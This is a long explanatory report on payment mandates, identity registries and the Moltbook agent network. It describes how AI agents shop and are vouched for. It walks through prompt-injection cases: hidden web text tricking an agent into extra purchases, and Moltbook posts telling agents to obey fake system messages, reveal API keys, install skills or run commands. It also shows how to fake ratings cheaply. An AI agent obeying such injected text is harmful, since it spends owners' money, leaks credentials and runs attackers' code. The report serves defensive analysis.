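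AP2 limits what an agent can buy by product number, so the manager can authorise the Ridge and the Forge but not "comfortable safety shoes" in general. This is awkward for one of the documentation's examples, in which a user wants two concert tickets near the stage, for at most 1,000 dollars, as soon as they become available. The seller may not have assigned product numbers to those seats yet. It can ask the user to come back and confirm, but then the agent can't complete the purchase alone.

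Version 0.2 has no standard limit on the delivery address either, so the thief who diverted the joinery's oak to Dock Road could divert the shoes too. Companies can define new limits, but a shop must refuse any mandate with a limit it doesn't recognise. An address limit would therefore initially block purchases at every shop that hadn't updated its software.

Inconsistent units can also cause errors. AP2 specifies that the price limit is in cents, so 119.99 dollars is written as 11999, but the documentation's example of this limit is 100.50. If one company's software wrote the limit in cents and another's read it as dollars, the manager's limit could rise a hundredfold.

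A hijacked agent might also use the same open mandates to buy twice, ordering the Ridge from Bootroom and the Forge from the other shop for up to $239.98 in total. Both shops would see a valid order. AP2 forbids a second attempt unless the agent has a receipt showing that the first failed, and its designers suggest that ordinary code, rather than the language model, control the signing key. The credential provider sees both payments and may refuse the second, but AP2 doesn't require it to. This is surprising because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

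### When the wrong pair arrives

On Friday the manager opens the box and finds the wrong shoes. How much the records help depends on what went wrong.

| Mistake | What the records show |
| --- | --- |
| Bootroom packed the Forge by mistake | The signed offer names the Ridge, but no mandate records what went into the box |
| The agent ordered sandals | The order breaks the signed limits, so Bootroom should have refused it |
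| The manager wanted steel toecaps, which the Ridge lacks | She approved the Ridge, and the agent ordered it |

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes how to check the evidence. An investigator recomputes the hash of Bootroom's offer and compares it with the one in the payment mandate, then verifies the signatures and limits and confirms that both receipts refer to the right mandates. If everything matches, the documents belong to the same purchase and nobody has altered them, which makes them much better evidence than the order history of a shared account.

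But no single company necessarily has all the evidence. The credential provider has a record that the manager authorised 116 dollars for Bootroom, but it must get the details of the goods from the agent or from Bootroom. AP2 has no automatic way to request these details yet, and no rule on how long anyone must keep them. If the company behind the agent has deleted its copy, Bootroom, the shop the manager is complaining about, may have the only one left.

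### How Visa's protocol differs

AP2 leaves it to others to establish whether an agent is trustworthy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025 with Cloudflare, Microsoft, Shopify and others, addresses this. It uses signed web requests, much as Web Bot Auth does. Davidovic and Tourpe describe Visa's and Mastercard's work on KYA as combining registration, cryptographic signatures and payment tokens to help distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots.

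Suppose hidden text on a web page tricks the manager's agent into ordering three pairs. The agent is still the one Visa registered, so its signature is valid and Bootroom recognises it as legitimate. An AP2 mandate would stop the order because the manager authorised only one pair. If an unknown agent arrives with valid mandates for one pair, it passes AP2's checks, but Bootroom learns nothing about who built the agent or how it has behaved elsewhere.

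A shop could sensibly use both. Visa also has a broader programme, Intelligent Commerce, in which agents shop within predefined limits, so customers who use Visa's system may have spending controls without AP2. But registration gives Visa influence over which agents shops will trust.

### Tying an agent to a company

Neither scheme is designed to prove that an employee had the right to let an agent spend the company's money. GLEIF's proposal addresses this gap and comes closest of these schemes to the IMF note's idea of linking bots to legal entities. It builds on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a unique code for a company or other organisation. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds signed credentials that link the code to particular people in the organisation and their roles.

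GLEIF would extend the chain to software with a new Agent Mandate Credential. In its example, a chief financial officer wants an agent to move the company's money between currencies. The limits below are illustrative:

1. The company has an LEI, and a vLEI credential confirms that the officer holds that position.
2. The officer signs an Agent Mandate Credential that lets the agent exchange up to 50,000 dollars at a time until 30 June.
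3. The agent prepares an exchange of 40,000 dollars and sends it to a payment provider with the whole chain of credentials.
4. The provider verifies the company, the officer's role and the mandate, checks that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the amount with the limit.
5. The provider makes the payment with account details that the agent never sees, and the system adds a signed entry to the agent's activity log.

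The officer can issue the credential without asking an outside company to approve each new agent. GLEIF considers this important because agents may work in groups and exist only briefly. Companies that require two people to approve a payment would also need two signatures on the mandate.

GLEIF also separates facts that the credential can fix in advance from facts that may change before a payment. The 50,000-dollar limit is part of the credential. A fresh check is needed to establish whether the agent has used up a monthly allowance or whether a government has just put the recipient on a sanctions list. In a card payment, the bank that checks the available balance can also check these facts. In some newer systems, such as those using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), there may be no single company that knows how much the agent is still authorized to spend.

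The design is at an early stage. The GLEIF paper describes the Agent Mandate Credential in one place as the agent's identity, with its limits in a separate credential, and in another as the document that contains the limits. It leaves open the credential's format and whether an agent may delegate to sub-agents. Payment providers also lack a standard interface for checking the chain, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to adoption. The paper doesn't represent GLEIF's official position, though GLEIF would benefit if companies needed an LEI to use agents. Shoppers don't ordinarily have LEIs, so the proposal would mainly help businesses.

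### Did the manager intend the purchase?

AP2's designers want "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". Even if everything works properly, the mandates can prove only that someone authenticated herself on the trusted surface and approved a list that included the Ridge.

The agent wrote that list. If a web page manipulated the agent on Monday, the page could have influenced which shoes the manager saw, and her signature would make the result look like her own choice. She may also have approved the list without reading it, as people do with many prompts. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants, which should catch a crude misunderstanding, but she may still not notice that the Ridge lacks a steel toecap.

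AP2 allows two signing arrangements. In one, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the list and signs with its own key after she agrees. The second is simpler to set up, but the evidence of her consent is then the company's word, even in a dispute over whether its app showed her the list.

Gong's provenance check would require more evidence, including the original instruction and the data and tools behind each action. The manager's instruction from Monday, "steel toecaps, size 43", would show that the agent had made the mistake. AP2's mandates have no standard field for that instruction, and one of AP2's aims is to keep users' conversations private. The agent's provider could store the instruction separately and release it only in a dispute, but might be reluctant to release evidence against itself.

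### Who pays for the agent's mistake

AP2 provides evidence for a dispute but doesn't determine who loses the money. If the agent orders sandals, the manager can argue that Bootroom accepted an order that AP2 required it to refuse. If the agent orders the Ridge, it has acted within its mandate, and the manager's own approval is the best evidence against her.

Davidovic and Tourpe consider the law on AI agents' payment mistakes unclear. Liability rules generally assume that a person intended the act and directly caused the result. If an agent invents a fact and sends money to the wrong place, it is hard to tell under existing rules whether the payment was unauthorised or the customer was negligent. The model's developer may also be liable under product liability law, but that law wasn't written for systems whose behaviour changes after sale.

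GLEIF is more confident that existing law can assign responsibility, and sees proving who authorised what as the harder problem. It cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who argues that contracts should normally settle how much authority a user has given an agent. It also cites lawyers who expect courts to look first at the agent's terms of service. They expect these terms to make users responsible for as much as possible, although consumer protection law may limit this.

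These views can be reconciled. A court will eventually decide, but the manager can't easily predict its decision when she signs the mandate. She would probably bear the loss at first, which may be only the return postage for shoes but could be 1,000 dollars for non-refundable concert tickets.

GLEIF suggests studying whether liability could depend on the quality of the mandate, just as liability in card schemes already depends on how strongly the customer proved her identity. An agent provider that signed mandates for its users might then have to bear more of the losses than one whose users signed with their own keys. This would give providers a reason to collect better evidence. Davidovic and Tourpe also suggest that payment networks create dispute procedures for purchases by AI, with a clear division of liability.

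### Fraud models trained on people

Davidovic and Tourpe write that traditional fraud models rely on patterns of human behaviour and become ineffective when agents make purchases. They give no data, and the claim seems too broad. A model that uses typing speed or the usual hour of shopping will probably do badly, since an agent doesn't type and may buy at three in the morning. But an unusual amount or an unfamiliar delivery address could still be suspicious. Agents could also cause false alarms, for example if thousands order the same discounted shoe within a second.

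AP2 could help because a payment can include a signal that an agent was involved, which lets a bank judge it differently from a person's purchase. The trusted surface can also record signs of risk when the user approves the mandate. A bank could then apply its existing models to Monday's approval, when the manager was holding the phone, and assess Wednesday's purchase by other means.

New fraud models need examples to learn from. If agents made the same share of a bank's payments as of Uber's trips and deliveries, the bank would have to process about 635 million payments to see 1,000 from agents. If one in 1,000 of those was fraudulent, the bank would have only one example of agent payment fraud. Banks will therefore probably depend on fixed spending limits for some time, even if their fraud models eventually adapt.

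### What is in use

| Scheme | Status in the sources |
| --- | --- |
| Visa's agent programmes | Live transactions since December 2025, according to GLEIF |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Live transactions since December 2025, according to GLEIF |
| AP2 | Version 0.2 and sample code published; FIDO working groups continue the standard |
| vLEI | Existing credentials for companies and the people who represent them |
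| Agent Mandate Credential | Proposal without a technical format |
| Mandatory KYA for agents | A question for regulators to consider, according to Davidovic and Tourpe |

GLEIF gives no transaction numbers for Visa or Mastercard, and it doesn't separate purchases that used the Trusted Agent Protocol from others in Visa's programme. Ayers writes that agents drove more than $22 billion of online sales by Black Friday 2025. That total is hard to reconcile with the few hundred orders DoorDash counted, unless it includes sales in which an AI tool only recommended a product.

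Some companies have started selling through agents without waiting for a common KYA standard. Davidovic and Tourpe describe a checkout inside ChatGPT that uses ordinary card processing for merchants, and Amazon's "Buy for Me", in which Amazon's assistant visits other companies' websites and completes purchases there. Amazon went to court, however, to keep Perplexity's agent out of its own store.

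AP2 will probably spread unevenly, because the shop and the agent's platform both have to adopt it. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), launched in January 2026 to connect shops with agents, activates AP2 mandates only if both support them. If Bootroom doesn't support them, the manager may have to go through an ordinary checkout and approve the shoes herself.

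## ERC-8004: a public blockchain registry of agents

The payment schemes all depend on an organisation, such as a bank or a card network, to vouch for somebody. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for a public list of AI agents with customer ratings, is meant to work without one. Anybody can join the list, and no company runs it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft in *ERC-8004*. According to a guide by Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard. The list opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two others, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

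A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly. They follow a fixed procedure to agree on each new entry, so no single operator can alter or delete an old one. Ethereum and similar blockchains also run programs called smart contracts. A user needs only a key pair and a wallet, which is software that holds the key pair. Reading the record is free, but adding an entry costs a small fee, called gas.

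ERC-8004 consists of three smart contracts, called registries:

| Registry | What goes in | What a buyer can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The owner registers the agent and links to a file with its name, description and services | How to reach the agent and where to send money |
| Reputation | A customer enters a number, with optional labels and a link to evidence | How others have rated the agent |
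| Validation | The owner requests a check, and a validator enters the result | Whether someone independent has checked the agent's work |

The validator might rerun the job, with a deposit it could lose for cheating, or check a cryptographic proof. The Validation Registry had not opened on any of the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

Each agent's number is a token that its owner can sell. A sale clears the agent's payment address, but the ratings are tied to the number, so a swindler could presumably get a good reputation by buying the number of a well-rated agent.

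### Buying from a stranger with x402

Suppose the joinery's purchasing agent wants a forecast of oak prices, and an unknown agent called Grain offers one for 40 cents. ERC-8004 doesn't cover payment, but its designers expect agents to use systems such as x402, which Coinbase developed for small payments over the web. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how x402 works. Together, the two systems would work like this:

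1. The joinery's agent looks up Grain in the Identity Registry and downloads its file, which contains the address of its server.
2. It gets Grain's average rating from the Reputation Registry. For a larger purchase, it might also look for a validation.
3. It requests the forecast. Grain's server replies with the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price.
4. The agent signs an authorisation to pay 40 cents in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and sends the request again with the authorisation attached. The authorisation names the recipient and contains a single-use number, so nobody can charge it twice.
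5. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits the payment to the blockchain, and Grain sends the forecast.
6. The joinery's agent can rate Grain and attach a reference to the payment.

Jin and Chen (2026) analysed 11.64 million x402 payments in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. Xiong and colleagues point out that such payments look the same on the blockchain as other transfers authorised in the same way, which makes them hard to count exactly.

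### Why the designers want no central issuer

De Rossi and colleagues argue that the A2A protocol assumes agents already trust each other. They want to give agents a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier" so that agents from different organisations can trade without that trust. Grain could keep its identifier when it moved to another marketplace, and no company could remove it from the registry the way Amazon shut out Muse.

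This also reflects the wider culture of cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes avoiding trusted intermediaries as one of that culture's core values, but adds that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a single registry contract would itself force every agent to use one method of finding others.

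The disadvantage is that nobody can keep swindlers out. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputations of fake agents, and leaves other companies to build better rating systems on the public data. The registry also doesn't require an agent's owner to prove who they are. If Grain takes the 40 cents and sends nothing, the joinery knows the number of the agent that cheated it, but may have nobody to pursue.

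### What the registrations contain

Because the registries are public, outsiders can audit them, which they couldn't easily do with Visa's list of agents. Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and recorded the fees and x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
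| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations, or 7 per cent, had a valid file that listed at least one service. Even this may overstate the number of working agents, because Xiong and colleagues counted any service that the file declared, although the paper's abstract calls the services "live".

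Many of the rest came from mass registration. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of the agents, up to 182 at a time. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. But mass registration isn't necessarily fraudulent. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, which probably belong to the platform's users.

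*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found even less activity among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum. It used data from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), which runs to 9 April. Only 67 agents listed a service and 628 had a rating. Nineteen had a description, a service, a rating and a registration on another blockchain. Ten wallets owned 51 per cent of the agents.

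The two studies cover different periods, and neither captures trade that isn't recorded in the registry. But they agree that the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are trading.

### How the researchers flagged fake reviewers

ERC-8004 doesn't let an agent's owner rate the agent from the address that owns it. But the owner can create a new wallet, send it enough money for the transaction fee, and rate the agent from there.

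Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first transfer to the wallet that sent it, then found the wallet that had first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers as a possible Sybil group if their funding led back to the same source, then recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
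| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money is weak evidence by itself. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could also have a common funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges.

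Their own data give another reason for caution. On Base, the method flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that came with a claimed proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues say that anyone can make up such a proof, but 669 of the 770 ratings contain a payment number, and they traced all of these numbers to actual payments. At least 612 of the flagged ratings therefore refer to real payments. Some may come from owners who paid their own agents. However, 668 of the 669 payments went through a single marketplace's escrow account, so the method may also have flagged real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded.

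The reviewers' behaviour is more convincing evidence. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets were never active again. The exact percentages could be too high, but most of the ratings on BSC and Base clearly don't come from independent customers.

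Ethereum looks better, since 84 per cent of its rated agents kept at least one rating. But Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that one reviewer wrote 65.8 per cent of the ratings in their sample, and that only 18 of the 628 rated agents had more than one reviewer. A lone reviewer with its own source of money would pass the funding test, so the remaining ratings may still come from very few reviewers.

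### Why the ratings can't be trusted

Xiong and colleagues give three reasons in their abstract why the ratings don't work as a signal of trust. One is that the numbers don't measure the same thing. Reviewers can enter almost any number and choose their own labels, so an average may combine satisfaction, response time and revenue in dollars. Looking at one label at a time doesn't solve this, because even under "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers apparently used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100.

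Few ratings come with evidence of a purchase. On each blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never sent a USDC payment of the kind x402 uses. Some may have paid from another wallet or tried a free service, but a buyer can't tell them apart from reviewers who made up their ratings.

The third reason is that faking a reputation costs almost nothing. Suppose Grain has eight honest ratings with an average of 70, and the joinery's agent buys only from agents with at least 90. If *n* is the number of ratings, *m* their average and *t* the target, Grain's owner can reach the target with one rating of

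(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* = 9 × 90 − 8 × 70 = 250.

The nine ratings then total 810 and average 90. The median fee for a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum, so this would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base. A competitor could also lower an agent's average in the same way. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 could reduce that average to zero.

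If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, the owner would need several perfect ones:

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) = 8 × 20 / 10 = 16.

These would cost 4 cents on Base, 7 cents on BSC or 88 cents on Ethereum. They could all come from one wallet, though using sixteen would look less suspicious but cost slightly more to set up. Most real agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one perfect rating to reach 90.

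Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with the potential gain. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the cost of a fake rating. Few people would commit fraud for 70 cents, even at that ratio, and the study doesn't show that anybody lost money by relying on a false score. The danger would grow if agents began to rely on these ratings for larger purchases.

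### What the remedies would cost

Limiting the range of ratings would be easy and would stop the most extreme attacks. Xiong and colleagues also recommend replacing the average with the median or something similar, to reduce the effect of any one outlier. But a median only helps while fake ratings are a minority. Grain's owner could outnumber the eight honest customers by submitting nine perfect ratings, which would cost about 2.4 cents on Base.

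Earlier drafts of ERC-8004 required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, but the contracts now in use don't. Authorisation would have kept out a competitor's rating of −155,000, though Grain's owner could have authorised his own fake customers. A dishonest agent could also have refused to authorise a customer it meant to cheat.

Xiong and colleagues also suggest accepting only ratings tied to a real payment or a verified task. For payments, the contract would have to confirm that the reviewer had already paid the rated agent. This would exclude ratings from people who had never bought anything from the agent, but Grain's owner could still pay himself. If sixteen of his wallets each bought a forecast, he would pay himself $6.40 in total and lose only the fees. Honest customers would have to reveal what they had bought and from whom, and free services would need other evidence.

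Reviewers could instead put down a deposit and lose it if someone proved their rating false. At 5 dollars a rating, Grain's owner would have to risk 80 dollars, but he would get it all back if nobody challenged him. Few honest customers would tie up 5 dollars to review a 40-cent forecast. Somebody would also have to judge the disputes, and would then have much of the power the designers wanted nobody to have.

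*AgentValve* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage from fake agents without identifying them. Agents set limits on how much they trust each other. If honest agents extend a total of 20 dollars of trust to the attacker's part of the network, the attacker can't increase that total by creating a thousand more agents. But an honest newcomer also starts with no trust and has to find someone willing to take the first risk.

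Hardware could make identities scarce. A manufacturer can build a secret key into each chip and vouch for the matching public key, and the registry could then accept only one reviewer per chip. Grain's owner would have to spend 800 dollars on sixteen 50-dollar devices instead of a few cents. But he could reuse them to rate thousands of agents or rent them to other swindlers. Everyone would also have to trust the chip makers, and agents on machines without such chips couldn't leave ratings. ERC-8004 already allows secure hardware for validation, but it is used there to show which program ran and doesn't reveal how many reviewers belong to the same person.

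Linking agents to verified companies, for example through GLEIF's company identifiers, would give the joinery someone to pursue and make fake customers more expensive to create. It would also bring back a central authority, since an issuer would decide who counts as a company. The registry could stay open, because buyers already have to choose which reviewers to include when they use its function for averaging ratings. The joinery's agent could include only ratings from verified companies. If most buyers did the same, a programmer without a company could still register an agent, but ratings from customers who also lacked companies would no longer help him sell to those buyers.

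## Moltbook: a social network of agents without verified owners

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and people may only watch. Like ERC-8004, it admitted agents without verifying their owners, and its posts were public. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, after an AI assistant wrote all the code for him. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion spread widely. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* reports that Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site. Schlicht joined Meta's AI laboratory.

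By then, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, but most had probably never posted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found only 120,811 accounts with at least one post in the first 40 days. Still, the site remained active after its week of fame, and by October *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) had counted over 4 million posts and about 185,000 active agents.

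### How an agent joined

Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how such an agent joined:

1. The owner gives the agent a link to Moltbook's instructions.
2. The agent registers with a single request and receives an API key, a password for software that it attaches to everything it posts.
3. The owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X.
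4. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it at regular intervals. Each time, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps posting or commenting.

Step 3 may not have applied to everyone, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Even when completed, the step shows only that somebody controls an email address and an X account.

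Moltbook later added a maths puzzle that an agent had to solve before its post became visible. This reverses the usual CAPTCHA, which asks for something that people find easy and machines find hard. The security company 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that a person could solve the puzzle by hand or pass it to a language model. Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a machine had helped to post. It wouldn't show who ran the machine or who had told it what to write, so it wouldn't stop a spammer who used one.

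10a Labs dates the puzzle to early February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues date it to 25 February. The earlier date seems more likely, because many posts from before the 25th were already marked as verified. In the week after the 25th, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent. The 25 February update also relaxed the rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it clearly didn't stop spammers from trying.

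### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what each user can see and change, but Moltbook's did not. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read the API keys of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. After Moltbook's first fix, outsiders could still change posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Moltbook completed the last fix about three hours after Wiz's first message.

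The API key was an agent's only proof of identity, so anyone who copied it could post as that agent. The record wouldn't show who had acted. Digital signatures would have limited the damage, because the private keys would have stayed on the owners' computers and the database would have needed only the public keys.

Wiz doesn't report that attackers forged any posts. But the posts that started the most famous episodes date from 28 to 30 January, when the database was probably already open, so even the account names on them may be wrong.

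### One owner or eighty-eight agents

The database listed about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents each, and Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But Gal Nagli, who led the research, had written on X that he registered 500,000 accounts himself with one agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If the total includes his accounts, the average for everyone else is about 59. Registered accounts also don't have to post, so the average is a misleading guide to who wrote what.

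Zerhoudi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which had more than one agent, and inferred that each agent had its own human and that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1 per cent of the accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Some of these may belong to people who joined X only to register an agent, and others to one person with a hundred agents, but the public record doesn't show which. One family of 167 agents shared the name "coalition_node", which suggests that at least some owners had many agents.

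The agents' descriptions of themselves were no more informative. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their description, and that descriptions and posts shared only 2.3 per cent of their vocabulary. The first figure probably overstates the mismatch, because every posting example in Moltbook's instructions used the "general" community. An agent that described itself as a chess player and discussed chess there would count as a mismatch. Still, most descriptions were variations on "AI assistant", which would not help anyone choose an agent to deal with. A2A's Agent Cards and the files in ERC-8004's registry also rely on what owners write about their agents.

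### What the public record shows

Researchers could measure the network's structure without knowing who owned the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only 3.3 per cent of the time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents' interactions are a superficial imitation of human behaviour or a different kind of social life.

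Moltbook itself also strongly directed the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of its instructions with the agents' behaviour. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook put it on the checklist. An agent's behaviour may therefore owe as much to Moltbook's instructions as to its owner, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for it.

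Coordinated posting was easy to see. On 31 January, two accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in one minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found another four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li says they produced 32 per cent of all comments, but that is their share of the comments he collected. They produced only 3.4 per cent of the 3.86 million comments that he says agents posted in the first two weeks. The timing is still good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who ran the accounts or whether they had a single operator.

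### Malicious posts

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. It labelled 18.28 per cent as harmful. Most of these were "manipulative", the category on which human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48 per cent, were malicious in the sense of attempting a scam or a technical attack. A cybersecurity expert checked the posts in this category, so the figure is more reliable. Apart from financial scams, there were five main kinds:

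| Attack | What the post tells agents to do | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction hijacking | Obey a fake system message and upvote or follow someone | The attacker gains votes and visibility |
| Skill injection | Download a new skill from a stranger's server | The skill can change the agent's behaviour permanently |
| Credential theft | Reveal its API keys or use them for the attacker | The attacker can act as the agent |
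| Proxy installation | Send its requests through a "free" AI service | The service can read the requests and alter the answers |
| Host execution | Run a short command to join a project | The attacker's program runs on the owner's computer |

These posts often appeared among ordinary discussions of how to run an agent, where an agent looking for useful tools would find them. 10a Labs didn't measure how many agents obeyed.

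Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 7.2 per cent of a larger collection as malicious. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because their collection included comments and a later period, and they classified texts automatically by comparing each with labelled examples. In both studies, it's impossible to tell from the text alone whether an owner planned an attack or the agent was repeating something it had read.

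### Telling people from agents by their timing

Unknown owners' behaviour might still reveal them. Some researchers ignored the problem of unknown owners. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, assumed that no human users took part. Li, of Tsinghua University, instead tried to separate the agents that posted on their own from those that people prompted.

His method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. Li calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 and a coefficient of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.4.

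| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 82 per cent posted too rarely to be classified.

The method can also mistake an autonomous agent for a human-directed one. The heartbeat only wakes the agent, which then decides whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

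Interruptions have a larger effect. Moltbook went offline after the breach, for 44 hours according to Li. If an agent has 20 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours, its coefficient of variation is 1.4, so Li's method classifies it as human-influenced. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown. On 5 February, Moltbook also changed the heartbeat from every few hours to every 30 minutes, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half-hour for one day would score about 1.2, even if nobody had prompted it.

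Li's results for shorter periods fit this explanation. From 7 to 10 February, 39.3 per cent of accounts looked autonomous, compared with 15.3 per cent over the whole period. But only 9.2 per cent looked autonomous before the shutdown, which means much of the early posting really was irregular.

Li does not know how any account's owner behaved, so he uses the shutdown to validate his method. Moltbook had reset every API key, so owners had to enter new ones. He reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-directed agents returned first. Elsewhere, he writes that the autonomous agents returned first because they needed no manual work, which contradicts that conclusion. An account that posted before and after the shutdown may also look irregular because of the gap. The dates are doubtful too. The times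 Li gives for the shutdown are 68 hours apart, and 10a Labs recorded posts three hours after it supposedly began.

Other signs of human influence didn't support the timing evidence either. Promotional language and suspicious owner accounts were about equally common among regular and irregular posters. Li thinks timing and these other signs reflect different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but the result would also be expected if timing didn't detect human influence at all.

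Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing differently. Of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active, 99 posted and commented irregularly, but typically less than four minutes apart. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so they concluded that software was posting in bursts. That software could have been a simple script that did not use a language model to choose its actions.

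Regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose its own words, either. Owners write files that determine an agent's personality and how independently it acts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one set of instructions that tells the agent not to wait for human input. An owner could tell an agent to preach a religion every four hours, and Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous.

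Behavioural analysis is therefore good at detecting automation and coordination but poor at establishing who decided what to post. Li sensibly suggests testing the method next on agents whose prompts the researchers already know. Even if that test succeeded, the method might not stay reliable for long, because owners who wanted their agents to look autonomous could send prompts on a schedule.

### Who founded the religion?

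Li also traced each of six viral themes to the first post that contained its keywords. Cryptocurrency promotion, talk of consciousness and Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters, came from accounts that posted at irregular intervals. None of the six themes came from an account he considered clearly autonomous. He concludes that people were probably behind most of them.

Li also found that these themes became rarer after the shutdown, but this is weak evidence that people had been promoting them. Anti-human manifestos fell to about a seventh of their earlier share of posts, and Crustafarianism to about a third. The phrase "my human" also fell, to a quarter, even though Li attributes it to Moltbook's own instructions.

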